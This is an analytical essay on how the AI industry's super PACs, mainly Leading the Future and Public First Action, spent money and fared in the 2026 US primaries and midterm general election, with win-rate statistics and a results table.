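Excluding the two pending races, Leading the Future's candidates won 25 of 26, or 96%. A group can come close to that rate without changing any results. House incumbents who seek renomination usually win it about 98% of the time. Suppose a group backs 16 incumbents and 10 open-seat favourites, each of whom has an 80% chance of winning. Even if its advertising has no effect, it can expect about 16 wins from the incumbents and 8 from the favourites, or 24 out of 26. Luck could easily explain Leading the Future's one additional win.

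The mix of candidates in that example is invented, but the crypto industry's results show the same pattern. Fairshake, the super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in the 2026 cycle. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) splits the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races, where choosing candidates by coin toss would have picked about nine winners.

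A win rate also counts a race that cost $300,000 the same as one that cost $13 million. Public First Action's record of ten wins out of 11 looks much worse when weighted by spending, because about two-thirds of the money it had spent by the end of June went to its one loss, the Bores campaign. White's *Election results*, which tracks AI and crypto money together, found that super PACs got what they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but that 28% of their money went to the losing side.

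### The primaries where money could have mattered

Foushee's race in North Carolina is the one Public First is most likely to have changed. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that she led by a little more than 1,000 votes on primary night and faced a recount. The $1.6 million in advertising needed to sway only a few hundred people to make that difference. The network also backed two Republicans in Texas, Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, all of whom faced runoffs. CNBC's count implies that all three won.

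Leading the Future spent about $500,000 on Laurie Buckhout, who won the Republican nomination in another North Carolina district. In Texas, its Republican affiliate spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement for Chris Gober, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and he also won his primary. The group then pledged $1.5 million for three more Republicans with primary opponents: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Fox News said outside money could decide those primaries, since the districts were reliably Republican. CNBC listed Jackson as the group's only defeat, so all three must have won if the group kept its pledge. But President Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan, and his support may well have mattered more than the advertising.

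The technology industry's political spending fared worst in Illinois that spring. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, reported that the AI and crypto industries "mostly lost" there. Crypto accounted for most of that failure. It spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Senate nomination and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a House candidate, but both won.

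### The fall in spending

In July, Axios took the latest filings as a sign that the AI groups' biggest spending might still be ahead. Brad Carson of Public First Action told CNBC that his group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms.

Spending fell sharply instead. On 29 October Sledge reported that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only about $8.5 million into the general election, $7.4 million of it from Leading the Future and $1.1 million from Public First. Even without the $21.3 million spent on the Bores race, the networks had spent more than three times as much on primaries as on the general election.

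Sledge took the networks' payments from FEC records and used independent ratings to sort the races by how close they were. Only 5% of the direct spending, about $3 million, had gone to contested general election races, so roughly $5.5 million had gone to candidates who were expected to win or lose by a wide margin.

The result depends partly on the method, which counts only independent expenditures as "direct" spending and so leaves out issue advertisements by the nonprofits. It also depends on race ratings, which involve judgement. White's tracker, for example, counts a race as competitive if forecasters call it a toss-up or say it leans to one party, but not if they call it "likely" for either side. A race can also become close after a group has bought its advertising, as happened in 2026 with many seats that had looked safe for Republicans.

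The committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, will be the definitive check on these totals, but tallies from the days after the vote already allow a rough one. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's figure of about $10 million for Leading the Future's general election spending, again mostly on safe seats. That is $2.6 million more than Sledge found. Even if all the extra money went to contested races, their share of the two networks' spending would rise only to about 9%, so the late spending doesn't change Sledge's main finding.

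Published totals for the whole cycle differ more. Stan gives $79 million for all AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, gives $72.3 million, including $27.9 million from the industry's side. The industry figure looks too low, because Leading the Future had spent $24 million on primaries by the end of June and at least $7.4 million on the general election, for a total of more than $31 million. The $37.6 million that Citation Needed listed in early December fits those numbers better.

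### Public distrust of AI

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". On this account, the networks cut back because their money was embarrassing the candidates it was meant to help.

AI was unpopular. In an NBC News poll from March, 57% of voters said its risks outweighed its benefits, Fortune (2026) reported. On election day, local voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. Those votes are a biased sample of national opinion, since measures are most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project, but losing 40 of 41 is still a terrible result for data centres.

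AI's effect on votes for Congress is harder to judge. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But voters could give that answer about several subjects, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that more of them did so for others, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. In the Blue Rose Research poll, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues. The two polls are compatible if many voters disliked AI and cared about it more as the year went on, but still voted mainly on something else.

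Candidates' advertisements provide better evidence for Claypool's view. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which paid messages attacked technology companies or called for them to be held accountable. It puts spending on these advertisements at about $60 million "by some estimates", and says that Democrats and their allies ran just two that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to make the trend look large. It also counts advertisements about billionaires and electricity bills along with those about AI. But one of its examples is a North Carolina advertisement that attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support, which is the kind of attack a super PAC would fear.

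In September, Leading the Future announced another round of endorsements, this time of four House Democrats, while more than 170 Democratic organisers called on their party to refuse the money. An endorsement is the most visible kind of support and the easiest for an opponent to use. If the group had mainly worried about embarrassing the candidates it backed, it would have stopped endorsing them and kept paying for advertisements about drug prices under the name Think Big.

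Public First's spending is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Distrust of AI should have encouraged the network, which supports safety rules, to spend more. Instead, its spending fell by roughly 95%, from at least $20 million in the primaries to about $1.1 million in the general election by late October, while Leading the Future's fell by about 70%. The polls on AI do not show that voters disliked all AI companies' money, including Anthropic's, though that is possible.

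### Safe winners

A preference for safe winners better explains where Leading the Future spent its money in the autumn than why it spent so little. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that the goal "may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a few members who can stop regulation can be as useful as a majority that can pass it. Advertising for someone who is certain to win cannot change who holds the seat, so it can gain the group little beyond goodwill and a better win rate. White calls this the "back the winners" strategy and has documented it in the crypto industry since 2024.

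Advertising is also less useful in a general election than in a primary, because most people vote for their party's candidate in November regardless of advertising. The two AI networks would also have been competing with far more money from others. Advertising in House and Senate races passed $4 billion, and the networks' $8.5 million was about 0.2% of that.

A network that supports both parties has another reason to stay out of close general elections. A few dozen of those seats decide which party controls the House, and party leaders remember who spent money against them. Leading the Future could back a Democrat in one safe seat and a Republican in another without annoying either party much, but in a swing seat it would have had to choose between them. This seems the best explanation for the fall in both networks' spending, because it does not depend on whether the public likes a network's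 position on AI. However, it is an inference from their behaviour, and neither network is known to have given it as a reason.

### Money saved for 2028

Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of the campaign, twice what it spent on the general election. According to Gage, it told Politico afterwards that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort and 2028 will show who actually cares".

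The leftover money would look the same whether the group had planned to save it or had seen no race worth the expense in the September polls and come up with its long-term plan only in November. An announcement before the vote that the group was keeping a reserve would be better evidence of a plan. The major donors had also given nothing since February, so the group had to make its money last until they gave again, whenever that might be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed unlikely to encourage them. He said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

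Public First's reserves are harder to judge because the nonprofit holds most of its money. It could have been short of cash or had tens of millions of dollars.

### The November results

Democrats won a landslide. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. The table lists both networks' candidates in the races that drew the most attention and leaves out Leading the Future's many wins in safe seats.

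| Candidate | Party | Race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backed by Leading the Future** | | | |
| Darline Graham | Republican | South Carolina Senate | Lost |
| Aaron Flint | Republican | Montana 1 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout | Republican | North Carolina 1 | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez | Democrat | California 34 | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz | Democrat | Florida 25 | Won |
| **Backed by Public First** | | | |
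| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado 8 | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio 7 | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania 7 | Won |
| Scott Wiener | Democrat | California 11 | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas 35 | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama 2 | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida 25 | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas 9 | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska Senate | Won |

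Five of the six Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. A prediction based only on party would have been right for 12 of the 14 candidates. The networks' records in close races therefore mostly reflect how many Republicans each had backed. The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where the Democrat won.

The most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, according to Stan. Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records, and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million, including a primary runoff. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have helped, but Andrews did not need an AI backlash to win, since Democrats also won Senate races in Texas and Kansas that night.

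Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election, more than the $509,000 Leading the Future had spent on her primary. She lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, even though a new map had made the district more favourable to Republicans. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques through his primary, but he then lost the general election in a district that had also been redrawn in his party's favour.

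Gomez's result is the hardest to attribute to the national swing, because he was a Democratic incumbent in Los Angeles. Leading the Future had endorsed him in the spring, in the same round as Gottheimer. Guardrails Alliance spent against him, and tallies to 26 October list no spending by Leading the Future in his support. If the endorsement was meant to protect him from hostile spending, it protected him only from spending by Leading the Future itself. One result is not enough to tell whether the endorsement cost him votes.

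Gottheimer won his seat, which forecasters had rated solidly Democratic. White's tracker lists $512,385 in super PAC support for him but combines crypto and AI groups. Most of that money probably came from crypto groups, since tallies to 26 October include no spending on him by Leading the Future's network.

Groups on the other side also had perfect records. Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates in the general election, and Tomorrow Together, a newer super PAC that attacks candidates friendly to the AI industry, opposed six. All of them lost. Gage reports this as 11 for 11, although Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, which makes ten people. She also warns that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from the party. Opposing mostly Republicans made these groups' records look more impressive, just as backing incumbents had done for Leading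 the Future in the primaries.

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group outside both networks, campaigned more openly on AI in Kansas. It bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican the group supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost. It had spent only $81,000 on the race, so his loss is very weak evidence of whether voters will accept a pro-AI message.

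### What the networks said afterwards

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson told Politico, "We showed our might." Public First's description is fair for Leading the Future's close races, but Carson's claim is more doubtful. Four of the five Republicans in the table whom Public First had backed lost, and it spent far more on Bores than on any other candidate that year.

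That matters for the next Congress because Public First's strategy depends on having allies in both parties. It now has several Democrats indebted to it but far fewer Republicans. Ricketts is the main exception, and the network spent only $263,000 on him, in his primary. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can veto what they pass. Even the majorities Hashim described would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override a veto.

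Hashim expects strong AI legislation to be much more likely in the new Congress, although he does not think AI decided most people's votes. Leading the Future's statement discussed 2028 but not the new Congress. The group still has allies there, including the safe incumbents of both parties it supported, and it has always said it wants a bill with national rules for AI. The terms of such a bill will now depend largely on Democrats, many of whom have just won after campaigning against Big Tech.
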